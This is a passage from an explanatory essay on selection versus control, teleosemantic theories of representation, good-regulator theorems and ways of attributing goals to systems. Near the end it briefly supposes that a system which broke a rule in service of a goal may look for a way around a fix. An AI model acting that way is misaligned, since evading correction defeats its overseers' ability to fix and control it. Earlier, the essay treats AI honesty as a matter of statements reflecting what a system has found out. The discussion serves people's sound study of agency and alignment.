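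Another commenter thought Demski had made control sound like a poor substitute for search. The commenter's example was heating a hot tub from 60 to 102 °F, where trying out different heating schedules is pointless because none will beat leaving the heater on until the water is warm. People search, the commenter argued, when they don't know how to calculate the answer. Demski replied that search also needs knowledge, and works best in games like chess, where the rules are completely known and nothing is hidden or random. Both points seem right, and they mean that the absence of search is poor evidence of weakness. A thermostat, for example, doesn't search because a simple rule is good enough for its task.

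### Looking for a sharper criterion

The prototypes differ in several ways, and Demski considered whether any single difference could define the distinction. One candidate is the quality of feedback. If evaluating an option takes no resources, a program can check every option and output the best one, which is pure selection. The more resources each evaluation takes, the fewer options the program can check. When it can't check any, it has to commit to one without evaluating it first, which is pure control.

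This scale puts some systems in the wrong place. Stochastic gradient descent, the common form of gradient descent, estimates a network's error from a small random sample of the data, so its feedback is noisy. A chess program can't follow every line of play to the end, so it evaluates moves approximately. Demski still regards both as clear cases of selection. And a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is just as much a controller as one with an inaccurate thermometer.

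Whether choices affect later ones is a possible test for telling selection from control, but Demski offers a counterexample. A program that examines one timetable doesn't make the next one any better or worse, while a missile that turns left may lose the chance to turn right. The counterexample is the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about slot machines. Suppose one machine pays out on 60% of plays and another on 40%, and a gambler doesn't know which is which. The machines never change, so her plays don't affect her later chances. But she keeps the winnings and bears the losses from every play, and ten plays on the worse machine yield two fewer payouts on average than ten on the better one. She has to balance learning about the machines against playing the one that looks best so far, so Demski classes the problem as control.

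One criterion, suggested by the bandit, is whether only the final result counts, as in offline optimisation, or every result along the way does, as in online optimisation. If a network is trained in a laboratory, poor performance during its first million steps doesn't matter. It would matter a great deal if the network were answering a company's customers at the time, especially since gradient descent can make performance much worse for a while before improving it. Online optimisation also has to deal with conditions that change as it proceeds.

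Demski thought this was the best of the definitions. It handles the bandit correctly, and the thermostat too, since people have to live with the room's temperature every night. He also used it to explain a confusion about reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns from rewards. The method was originally meant for agents that learn while they act, but people often use it offline to produce an agent they deploy later. Noticing this made him less surprised that simpler search methods had beaten reinforcement learning on some problems.

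Demski's counterexample to the online/offline criterion is natural selection. He considers it obviously a selection process, yet it looks more like an online one, since organisms have to survive at every stage and there is no final output. Some commenters argued that it might be control instead, because it gets very imperfect feedback, each generation has to start from the one before, and most possible genomes are out of reach. It would then not be a counterexample, so the criterion holds up better than Demski's verdict suggests. He was also dissatisfied with the criterion because the difference between selection and control felt to him like one of type, close to the difference between a map and the territory it describes.

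### Processes inside other processes

Suppose a factory is choosing the temperatures at which its thermostat switches a heater on and off. With 32 options for each, there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 designs. The factory tries every design in a test room and manufactures the one that most reliably keeps the room at 20–21 °C. This is selection, because all the designs are available, one trial doesn't affect the next, and customers never use the rejected designs. The chosen design then works as a controller in a customer's bedroom.

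Controllers very often come from a search like this. Engineers may train a network to control a robot in a physics simulation, where they can easily run many trials, while evolution tests genes in the real world. The search and the controller it produces need separate scores. The factory's choice of design scores 10 bits compared with a random design, and the thermostat's work on one successful night scores 2 bits on one of the earlier baselines. The first score compares designs and the second compares temperatures, so it makes no sense to ask whether the factory or the thermostat optimised more.

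Search can also take place inside the controller. A more sophisticated thermostat might decide each evening whether the heater should be on or off in each of the next eight hours, by simulating all 2⁸ = 256 possible schedules and following the best. It is a perfect selector, and it scores 8 bits if one schedule is better than all the others in its model. Its performance as a controller depends on the real temperature in the morning. If the model assumes a closed window and the window is open, the room can still end up cold. Demski says that in cases like this, selection and control differ as map and territory do, which is partly why it bothers him when people mix them up.

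The third arrangement is a controller that steers a search. If each trial in the test room takes a night, testing all 1,024 designs takes almost three years. The factory might instead test a few, build a model of how performance depends on the two temperatures, and use the model to choose the next trial. Whatever chooses the trials is acting as a controller, because each trial uses up a night that the factory can't get back and the goal is to find a good design quickly. The controller might even search through its model to plan the next trial. Some existing algorithms model which candidates are likely to score well, but Demski notes that planning the trials in detail is usually worth the effort only when each one takes a lot of time or other resources.

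*On Goal-Models* (2026) finds similar layers in human life. A dancer controls her movements while performing, but she first had to select a piece to learn, and before that a style and a career. Selection seems to be the outer process here, and control the inner one. But the essay then suggests that people select the plans that best fit their idea of who they are, and constantly adjust their lives to maintain this idea. If so, the outermost process is control.

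### Two analyses of one system

At the end of his 2019 essay, Demski suggests that the distinction may separate kinds of analysis more than kinds of object. One can analyse a system from inside, by looking for its options, evaluations, beliefs and plans, or from outside, by asking how well its one output or path does in the real world. Either analysis can be applied to either prototype. A researcher who tests a newly trained network on fresh data treats the training process as if it had only one chance to produce a good result. A decision theorist who lists a thermostat's options and their expected utilities turns a control problem into one that a selection process could solve. Both analyses are useful for a chess program, the outside one for assessing its results against real opponents and the inside one for understanding its search through possible moves.

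This would explain why the criteria kept failing. Gradient descent is the same algorithm in a laboratory and on a live website, but people care about different results in each. Demski wrote, however, that he was probably still somewhat confused about the matter.

In his 2023 account of agency, he restates the distinction in terms of what utility depends on. In selection, the utility U(a) depends only on the chosen item a. The square-root program from the previous section is an example, since (x² − 2)² depends only on x. In control, the utility U(ω, a) also depends on ω, the state of the wider world, which the system may have to estimate.

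Suppose again that the thermostat's room reaches the wanted temperature range only if the heater runs on cold nights and stays off on mild ones. Then U(cold, on) and U(mild, off) are 1, and the utility of the other two combinations is 0. If a low reading in the evening means an 80% chance of a cold night, "on" has an expected utility of 0.8 and "off" has 0.2, so the heater should run.

Demski points out that one can also describe such a device as a selector that picks the option with the higher value of a new function V, where V(low reading, on) = 0.8 and V(low reading, off) = 0.2. V depends only on what the thermostat directly senses or controls, and the device behaves in exactly the same way. The disadvantage is that V contains a belief about the weather. If the owner moves to a milder region, where a low reading means only a 30% chance of a cold night, the probability changes in the control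 description and U stays the same, but in the selection description V itself has to change, to 0.3 for "on" and 0.7 for "off", as if the owner now wanted something different. Demski therefore expects the control description to often be simpler for a system that is good at controlling things.

The restatement makes the distinction precise but still relies on counterfactuals. Calculating U(cold, off) for a night when the heater ran requires working out what would have happened in that same world if it had stayed off. Demski admits that this part of the theory feels a little strange and might need changing.

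### Other ways to divide optimisation

A reviewer of Demski's essay preferred to distinguish internal from external optimisation. Internal optimisation is search. External optimisation, which Flint describes in *The ground of optimization*, is a system's tendency to move towards a target despite disturbances. An ordinary thermostat and its room show external optimisation without internal search. The reviewer also thought that internal optimisation is always external, because a search program reliably moves the computer's memory towards a good answer. Another commenter objected that a search based on a false model may achieve nothing in the outside world. They disagree about where to draw the system's boundary. A thermostat whose model wrongly has the window closed is an optimising system if we look only at its memory, but may not be one if we include the room. The distinction is useful in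 practice because we can look for search by inspecting the device's mechanism, and test for external optimisation by disturbing the room, for example by opening a window.

In 2021 Wentworth proposed a different contrast, between search in the territory and search in a map. Suppose we have a pile of rocks and want the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. We can compare the rocks one by one on a balance, throwing away any that are too heavy and keeping the best so far. Or we can first weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet. The algorithm can be the same in both cases. Making the spreadsheet takes extra work, but we can make it before we know the task and reuse it for other tasks. Using the balance requires fewer assumptions, since we don't have to assume that the spreadsheet is accurate or that we'll match the chosen entry to the right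 rock.

Wentworth argues that this is usually the better distinction, because alternatives that never happened exist only in a model. Natural selection samples only a relatively small part of the space of all DNA sequences, though it may seem to search the whole space. His distinction also separates two versions of the factory's procedure, trials in a real test room (search in the territory) and trials in a simulated room (search in a map). Demski would call both selection. One commenter doubted that the difference is deep, since a map is also physical and merely stores the same information somewhere else. Another noted that a map helps only with questions its maker anticipated, so a spreadsheet of rocks' weights is no use for finding the most beautiful rock.

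The essay *Optimisation* distinguishes two possible explanations for why something is very good at achieving an outcome. In predictive optimisation, predictions about how to achieve the outcome guide its behaviour, as when a hacker breaks into a system. In selective optimisation, a process of selection has favoured the behaviour because it worked, as when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. The predictions can also be a designer's. A thermostat is predictive if an engineer calculated its two switching temperatures, but an identical thermostat is selective if a factory found those temperatures by trial and error.

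These terms don't match Demski's. The essay counts tree search in the game Connect Four as predictive, while Demski counts game-tree search as selection. Commenters disagreed about gradient descent, which the essay lists as selective. One objected that it has no population of competing candidates, and another answered that it chooses among possible small steps. But the division helps predict how systems fail. According to the essay, predictive optimisers keep pursuing their goal in new situations, within the limits of their world model, while products of selection often do badly outside the conditions that shaped them. People may also underestimate how much optimisation went into a product of selection, because little computation is visible in it. For example, the factory's thermostat contains only two numbers, which took 1,024 trials to find.

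A commenter on *On Goal-Models* proposed a scale that fits many of these cases. It measures how large a gap a model has to bridge between the evidence and the real result. On this scale, a dancer who chooses which dance to learn is still exercising control, because she can't try the alternatives and has to predict things such as how well she will dance each one. If she learns six dances and performs them all for her coach, who then chooses one, the process is closer to selection. The coach only has to predict whether the competition's judges will agree. For a thermostat tested in a real room, the gap is the difference between that room and the customer's bedroom. Testing in a simulation adds the difference between the simulation and any real room, and an engineer who calculates the settings without a trial relies on the model for everything.

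## Deciding what an internal state represents

We can call a model inaccurate only if we know what it represents. For a spreadsheet of rocks' weights, we can ask whoever made it. We can't ask a thermostat what its sensor's state represents, so the answer has to come from something physical.

### Why correlation is not enough

One suggestion is that a sensor's state represents whatever it correlates with. Suppose a lamp stands next to a thermostat's sensor. The room is cold on half of all evenings, and someone turns on the lamp on half of the cold evenings and half of the warm ones. The lamp heats the sensor enough to make it read "high" even in a cold room. The sensor therefore reads "low" only when the room is cold and the lamp is off, which happens on a quarter of evenings.

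Information theory measures correlation by mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one variable saves in describing another:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) · log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))]

The reading has 0.31 bits of mutual information with the room's temperature and the same amount with the lamp, so we can't use mutual information to show that the reading is about the room rather than the lamp. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the room carries as much information about the sensor as the sensor does about the room, even though the room isn't about the sensor.

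Correlation also can't explain how a state could be wrong. On a cold evening with the lamp on, a "high" reading is wrong. But if a state means whatever reliably causes it, "high" means that the room is warm or the lamp is on, which is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. On the crude causal theory, her belief is that there is a cat or a small fox, which is true. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, a conversation between Ramana, Steve and John, Steve points out that people can also think about Santa Claus, who has never caused anything. He and Ramana agree that misrepresentation implies a norm. A state can be wrong only if it is supposed to match something, so a naturalistic account has to find a physical basis for that norm.

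### The frog and the fly

Biologists already use a norm of this kind when they say that a damaged heart isn't doing what hearts are for. Teleosemantics is the family of theories that explain a state's meaning by its function. Most of its defenders hold that a thing's function is the effect that led natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, to favour things of its type. A state can therefore have the function of matching the world even when it doesn't match it, just as a damaged heart can have the function of pumping blood even if it can't pump any.

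The standard example is a frog that darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which are often flies. Ruth Millikan holds that a representation always stands between a producer and a consumer. In the frog, the visual system produces the state and the prey-catching system consumes it. To find what the state represents, she looks at the past occasions that explain why evolution preserved the consumer, and asks what the state had to correspond to for the consumer to do its job. The tongue fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of it, so the state means that frog food is there.

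Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. She holds that a perceptual state represents whatever that system was selected to respond to. A frog's eyes and brain can't respond to nutritional value, so they can't have been selected for doing so. They respond to how an object looks, so on her view the state means that something small, dark and moving is there.

David Papineau starts from desires, whose content is the effect for which selection favoured them. A belief's content is then the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desire. If a desire for food and a certain belief lead someone to go to the fridge, the belief's content is that there is food in the fridge. Papineau long doubted that simpler creatures have states with determinate contents, but in 2016 he proposed a producer-consumer account that covers them too.

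The proposals disagree about when the frog makes a mistake:

| Proposal | What the frog's state means | Is snapping at a small, dark, moving pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food is here | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving is here | No |
| Nicholas Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food is here | Yes |
| Manolo Martínez | A fly is here | Yes |

Jerry Fodor argued that an appeal to functions can't settle what the frog's internal state represents. Suppose flies were the only small, dark, moving things in the frog's surroundings. Snapping at small, dark, moving things was then exactly as useful as snapping at flies. What the state represents therefore depends on how we choose to describe its function, so it isn't a natural fact about the frog. Millikan and Neander can both answer him, since each has a rule that picks out one content, but their rules pick out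 different ones.

Each rule also has awkward results. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimus. A mutation gives some of them a state that occurs when they see red, and because they enjoy it, they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. The climb keeps them away from predators in the valley, which is the only reason the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no predators here, even though a kimu would walk right up to predators to reach a red flag. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, red, but she offers it only for perception, and it can't explain thoughts about tomorrow, because future events can't cause present thoughts.

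Fred Dretske discussed a similar problem in bacteria whose internal magnets guide them down to the oxygen-free sediment where they can live. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. Either the magnets misrepresented where the sediment was, or they correctly represented the local magnetic field. The thermostat has the same problem when the lamp warms its sensor, because "high" is then true of the sensor but false of the room.

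Neander deals with such cases by asking which response was a means to the other. Selection favoured responding to light from the fly because this was a way of responding to the fly. Similarly, a thermostat's makers want it to respond to the sensor's own temperature only as a way of responding to the room's. The reading is therefore about the room, and the lamp makes it wrong. This seems right, but the thermostat's function comes from what people want, so the case can't show how meaning arises without minds.

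It is also debatable whether a thermostat's sensor represents anything. Tyler Burge objects that standard teleosemantics attributes representations too freely. Nicholas Shea's theory is stricter and requires a system to produce its outcome in response to a range of different inputs. A plant that closes its flowers only in response to temperature changes doesn't qualify, but one that also closes them in response to light changes barely qualifies. A thermostat that responds only to temperature would probably not qualify.

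Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, put more weight on what representations explain. Their example is Alice, who waits at a bus stop for a bus that the company has cancelled. Waiting is a bad way to get to the university, so either she is irrational or she has a false belief about the bus. If we know she is rational, she must be misrepresenting her situation. They think simple tracking, such as a bacterium's movement towards a chemical, can succeed without representation, but that learning from mistakes requires at least a rudimentary form of it. Fodor made a related point about the frog, which has no way to discover that it has swallowed a pellet. The thermostat can't discover its mistake about the lamp either. A device with a second sensor across the room could compare the two readings, which would be better evidence that it has something like a belief about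 the room.

### A map that draws itself

Demski's *Teleosemantics!* keeps the theory's central idea but does not limit it to biology. On this version, a symbol means whatever some process optimised it to reflect accurately. That process may be evolution, a person choosing words, or an algorithm training a network.

Demski came to this view because he was dissatisfied with comparing beliefs to maps. A paper map means something because people draw it and read it, which they can do only because they have beliefs. If those beliefs are maps in the head, something in the head has to read them, and that reader's beliefs need another reader. Demski wanted an account in which beliefs are more like a map that draws itself. If optimisation gives a state its meaning, the series of readers can stop, because natural selection doesn't have to understand a frog's brain to shape it.

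Demski objects to the view that a map can represent its territory just by corresponding to it, without a reader, because many things fit each other by accident, and false beliefs fit badly but still mean something. For example, a blindfolded person who believes she is in London when she is in Paris may have a detailed but entirely wrong picture of her surroundings. If her beliefs were about whatever they fit best, they might not be about her surroundings. On Demski's theory, they are, because her brain formed them to match her surroundings.

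The theory also explains why a map is about its territory and not the reverse. Changing either one could improve the fit between them, but the process that improves it changes the map. A thermostat involves adjustment in both directions. The sensor's state changes to match the room's temperature, so it is about the room. The heater changes the room to match the dial, so the dial's position isn't a report of the temperature, even though the two usually agree.

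Demski may not have ended the series of readers. In his wider account, whether something is optimising depends on an observer's beliefs, and the meaning of those beliefs presumably needs explaining too. A definition like Flint's, which refers only to how a system behaves under disturbance, would avoid this problem. But it would count an unheated room as an optimiser, and anyone using it would then have to explain why the room's temperature doesn't represent the weather outside.

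### Lies, hints and private meanings

Language is a harder test for the theory, because people use words for many purposes. In *Meaning and Agency*, Demski rejects the usual Bayesian account of communication, on which the meaning of a signal is whatever a listener can infer from it. On this account, a lie means the same as a true statement if the listener knows the speaker is lying, because she infers the truth from it. The account also can't distinguish what words literally mean from what they suggest. A commenter pointed out that economists in this tradition have written about lying, and that the problem arises mainly when everyone knows exactly what game they are playing and that everyone is rational.

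Suppose someone blurts out "your hair is a mess" because he has just noticed it. He chose the words to match the state of her hair, so that is what they mean. The listener may infer that he dislikes her, or that he thinks they are close enough friends for teasing, but he didn't choose the words to reflect either. Identifying meaning this way works well until the speaker is more tactful or cunning. He may then choose the words partly for what they suggest, which makes the suggestion part of what he optimised them for.

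Lies are a more serious problem. Someone who lies by saying "the sun is green today" hasn't chosen the words to match the sun, but the words still clearly mean that the sun is green. One could say that a lie means whatever belief it aims to produce in the listener, but that belief would need a meaning too. If its meaning also depended on what it aimed to communicate, perhaps to the listener's future self, the regress would never end. Demski doesn't think this necessarily defeats the proposal, but he worries that such an account would hardly constrain what anything means.

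*Teleosemantics & Swampman* looks instead at the whole community of speakers, who keep words meaningful by discouraging lies and correcting misuse. Abram's example is saying "wire" when he means a hose. It would be correct to say "Abram means hose", because he is optimising the word to correspond to hoses, but also correct to say that "wire" doesn't mean hose, because the community's more powerful process is working against him. He therefore makes meaning relative to an optimising process, so a speaker can be wrong by the standard of one process while his meaning is clear by the standard of another. Two communities can also use the same word for different things without either being wrong.

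The drawback is that "what does it mean?" has no answer until we say which process we have in mind. Suppose a manufacturer programs the thermostat's display to show 20.5 °C whenever the room is between 19 and 22 °C, because customers then complain less. The manufacturer has optimised the number to keep customers content. But the public still uses "°C" to mean temperature, so people would be right to call the display false when the room is at 19 °C, even though the state of the sensor behind it is still accurate.

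Demski sees honesty in AI systems as a question of whether they can join our linguistic community. To enforce honesty, people must be able to tell whether a system's statements reflect what it has found out, as an engineer could by comparing a device's display with its sensor. They also need a definition of what it means for a system to know something it doesn't report. Demski thinks a system that chooses everything for its consequences can still choose statements for their accuracy, because accuracy can be a lasting subgoal, but he would like a more detailed account of how this works.

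### Swampman and the writing in the dust

All of these theories explain meaning by a past process. Donald Davidson's Swampman, a thought experiment from 1987, is a creature with no such history. Particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy talks like him, and his friends can't tell the difference. But natural selection didn't shape the copy, and it has learned nothing, so on the standard theory nothing in its head has a function and none of its thoughts are about anything. Many people find this conclusion very hard to accept.

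Demski was happy to say that Swampman's thoughts have meaning, because we can understand them well as optimised to match the world. James Diacoumis objected that no process had optimised them. Demski replied by distinguishing two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if an optimising process produced it. It is structurally optimised if the hypothesis that it is optimised predicts its features well, whatever its origin. Swampman is optimised only in the structural sense.

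The structural sense has its own problem. The universe contains so much gas and dust that somewhere, at some moment, it will form the pattern "1+1=2". One might reply that "somebody optimised this" is a bad hypothesis about dust, which is nearly always random. Demski doubts that this helps, because the hypothesis does very well for that one patch at that one moment, and we should be able to judge things individually. So if structure is enough to give Swampman's thoughts meaning, it seems to be enough for the dust too, and if meaning also requires history, then neither the thoughts nor the dust mean anything.

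Ramana and colleagues discuss a way to make the structural sense more exact. John proposes that a thing is well modelled as optimised for an objective if the shortest program that generates it has the form "find the x that scores highest on this objective, within these constraints". Steve objects that the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe would compress everything, including rocks. John replies that we should measure how much an objective shortens the description, given what we already know.

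In the previous section, a factory chose one of 1,024 thermostat designs, and naming the design takes 10 bits. Suppose the listener can simulate the test room and knows eight goals that a factory might have. Naming the goal takes 3 bits, and she can work out the design from it, which saves 7 bits. If she knew nothing about rooms, describing the goal would take far more than 10 bits and save nothing. The test gives a usable answer for a device of unknown origin, but the answer depends on what the person applying it already knows.

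Those who think a state's meaning depends on its history have several replies. Demski suggests that Swampman's thoughts might lack meaning only at first. As he looks around and thinks about where he is, his brain starts to optimise his beliefs to match the swamp, while the writing in the dust drifts apart. This reply doesn't work if only evolution can give thoughts their meaning. Demski also half-seriously suggests that whoever invents the example has done the optimising, and some commenters took this more seriously. One noted that most creatures formed by chance would have nonsensical memories, so the philosopher has selected a coherent one.

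Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a claim about the actual world, like the claim that water is H₂O, which would not be refuted by imagining a world where another chemical behaved just like water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that a Swampman might well have thoughts but denies that this matters. Millikan and Neander go further and hold that the intuition that Swampman has thoughts is false. Critics of Papineau answer that if thoughts could exist without a history of selection, having thoughts can't consist in having such a history. That seems right as an objection to a theory of what meaning is, but it matters less for judging real systems, since all of them have a history.

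One commenter on Demski's post tries to show that Swampman has thoughts but the pattern in the dust has no content. He borrows Millikan's producers and consumers but defines them by what they do now, not by what selection favoured them for. Swampman has a visual system that produces states and a motor system that uses them, so his states have content. No mechanism produced the pattern in the dust for any consumer, so any meaning a passing reader finds in it comes from the reader. The commenter admits that a historical theory lets us identify which consumer the process of selection served, while his own may leave several candidates. His is still the most practical reply, because we can inspect a device's wiring even if its records are lost.

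### Does good control require a model?

One can also start from a system's success, rather than from a particular state, and argue that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a representation of them. Bielecka and Miłkowski, for example, appeal to a theorem from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970).

In the theorem, events in a system S and actions of a regulator R together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of Z, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are, as small as possible. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state of S must lead to the same outcome, because if they led to different outcomes, shifting probability towards the more common one would lower the entropy. We can therefore keep one action for each state and drop the rest. The simplest optimal regulator is a function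 from states of S to actions, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model. In the thermostat, it assigns "on" to cold nights and "off" to mild ones.

This result is much weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby note that some optimal regulators are not models in their sense, though they call these unnecessarily complex. A device that always left the room at 5 °C would count as optimal because the outcome has low entropy, even if the room should be warmer. The function may also assign the same action to every state, so a wedge that holds a door open in all weathers would count as a model of the weather.

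Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reach a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it has at least two actions.
- Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them don't change over time.
- The agent follows a fixed rule that turns a goal and the history so far into an action, without randomness.
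- A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in one state leads to another. If n is greater than 1, the agent's rule alone determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

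The proof works by giving the agent choices between two incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. Roughly, suppose we ask the agent to get a result either at least k times in 50 attempts or fewer than k times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. If it switches from the first goal to the second when k passes 40, it is acting as though the result has a probability of about 0.8. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error in this estimate is at most about 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.03 when n is 501. When n is 2, the bound is 0.75, which is too large to rule out any probability.

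Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action need not contain any such model, because its behaviour is compatible with every value of P. This fits the thermostat, which can't follow an instruction such as "first warm the room, then let it cool to 15 °C", so the earlier theorem doesn't apply to it.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, researchers trained agents that completely failed at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents managed longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions, that the agent sees the whole state and that it never acts at random.

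The theorem establishes that the agent's rule contains the information. It doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan, or that any particular state inside the agent represents anything. The recovered model is also close to the truth by construction, so it can't capture what the agent gets wrong. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that could, in which the agent does well by the standard of its own model. The same method then recovers that model, including its mistakes, but the variant assumes that the agent has a model.

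Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result that covers every good regulator, including the thermostat. In their model, time moves in discrete steps and nothing is random. An observer chooses a "good set" of joint states of device and environment. The device is a good regulator if some non-empty part of the good set is closed, meaning that once the device and environment are in it, they never leave. The observer can then interpret each state of the device as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that occur with that device state in the closed set.

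Suppose the room can be at 20.2, 20.4, 20.6 or 20.8 °C. It warms by 0.2 degrees a minute with the heater on and cools by 0.2 with it off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 20.8 and on at 20.2. When the heater is on, the room is at 20.2, 20.4 or 20.6, so the observer attributes to the thermostat the belief that the room is at one of these temperatures. If a minute passes without the heater switching off, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is now at 20.4 or 20.6. The thermostat's "belief" still includes 20.2. The theorem permits this, because a belief may lose information as long as it doesn't exclude anything that is still possible.

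Virgo and colleagues prove that a device is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. These beliefs can be wrong, since the environment in the model need not match the real one. For example, a thermostat whose model leaves out a lamp in the room can "believe" that the room is at 20.4 degrees or above when it is at 17.

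But the theorem also covers a doorstop, which has only one state, so its single belief never changes and the model is trivial. A detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, is at the other extreme. The thermostat, with its two overlapping beliefs, is close to the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, and they stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the device, because she chooses the boundary, the good set and the closed set. So good control does not by itself show that a system has a model worth looking for. Success at many different goals that each take many steps is much better evidence.

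### Information that makes a difference

None of these theorems identifies which of a system's many correlations matter to it. Virgo and colleagues mention, as one descendant of Conant and Ashby's idea, a definition of semantic information that Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert published in 2018. It counts only the information about the environment that a system needs to keep existing. To test for this, one scrambles the correlation between system and environment, leaves everything else about each unchanged, and checks whether the system becomes worse at maintaining itself.

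A thermostat lasts just as long whatever its sensor reads, so by this definition it has practically no semantic information about the room. We can adapt the test by replacing survival with the goal of a warm room. Suppose again that half of all nights are cold, and that a thermostat succeeds every night by running the heater only on cold nights. If we feed it readings from randomly chosen other nights, it still runs the heater half of the time but succeeds on only half of the nights, so its correlation with the weather matters. Scrambling its correlation with the lamp would do no harm and might help, so the test distinguishes the room from the lamp, which mutual information couldn't do. However, the adapted test requires us to say what the goal is, and a system that has always misread its surroundings would have no useful correlation to scramble.

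Even a system with many accurate and useful representations may not be much of an agent. Shea (2026), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, points out that views like Dennett's already require some coherence, since incoherent behaviour has no pattern for an observer to describe. On a realist view, each internal state can have its content independently of the others, and nothing guarantees that the states work together. Shea therefore argues that realists should also require coherence when they explain agency.

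He uses "coherence" to mean, roughly, that a system doesn't undermine with one action what it is trying to achieve with another. Someone at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep her friends' good opinion has to weigh these goals against each other in a fairly stable way, or she will achieve neither. A box might contain a thermostat that heats the room below 20 °C and a separate cooler that runs above 19 °C. Each has an accurate sensor and responds to it correctly, but at 19.5 °C both run at once, and the box uses electricity to keep the room at about the same temperature.

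Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree, and notes that people are often incoherent too. He thinks more sophisticated systems need more of it, because a system with more goals and more ways to pursue them has more ways to interfere with its own actions. The box needs only a rule that stops the two devices from running together. For a system with thousands of learned goals, we could not work out from accurate representations of each goal which ones it will act on when they conflict.

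## Attributing goals from behaviour and causal structure

The obvious way to find out which goals a system acts on is to watch what it does and infer them, since a record of actions doesn't contain the goals themselves. Knowing the goals matters most after something has gone wrong. If a system broke a rule by accident, fixing the weakness that allowed it may be enough, but if breaking the rule served a goal, the system may look for a way around the fix.

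### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's construction. From the design stance, we assume that it works as designed. From the intentional stance, we predict that it will act rationally on the beliefs and desires we attribute to it.

The physical stance works better for a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The intentional stance works better for the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, an example from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The network plays well even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. For a thermostat,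 which Dennett called the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, the mechanical description "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room close to the setting".

Philosophers disagree about what a successful prediction of this kind shows. Instrumentalists hold that attributing a goal is only a useful way of predicting behaviour, while realists also require the system to have the right internal state. Dennett took a position in between. He held that a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than listing them would, and that the patterns we see from the intentional stance are real in this sense.

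Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook counts a thermostat as an agent, while Dretske held that it only behaves like one in some ways. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, leave this question open and study what it takes to treat a system as if it were an agent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems true of all the tests below, but the fit is better evidence if the model still predicts correctly after we change the system's surroundings, because it is then less likely to be accidental.

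### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They call a description of a system a "device" if it maps inputs directly to outputs, and an "agent" if it names a goal and derives the outputs from that. The test needs a record of the system's inputs and outputs, a list of possible devices, a list of possible goals, and a model of the environment. It has three steps:

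1. Calculate how probable each device makes the recorded actions, and average the results, weighting each device by its prior probability. Call the average D.
2. For each goal, work out the best action in every situation. Assume that an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Average the probability of the recorded actions over all goals and all values of ε, and call this A.
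3. Give "agent" and "device" equal prior probability. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent as A/(A + D).

The method was tested on a system that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In this test, a device reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move, while each agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons.

| What the system did | Better hypothesis | Approximate odds |
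|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The last row shows a weakness of the test, which picks the better of two hypotheses even when both are poor. Assigning probability 1/4 to each of the four moves would have predicted the random path about 20 times better than the device hypothesis did. The result also depends on which agents the list includes. When the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the test favoured the device hypothesis over agents with a single fixed goal, but strongly favoured agents that can change goals along the way over the device hypothesis.

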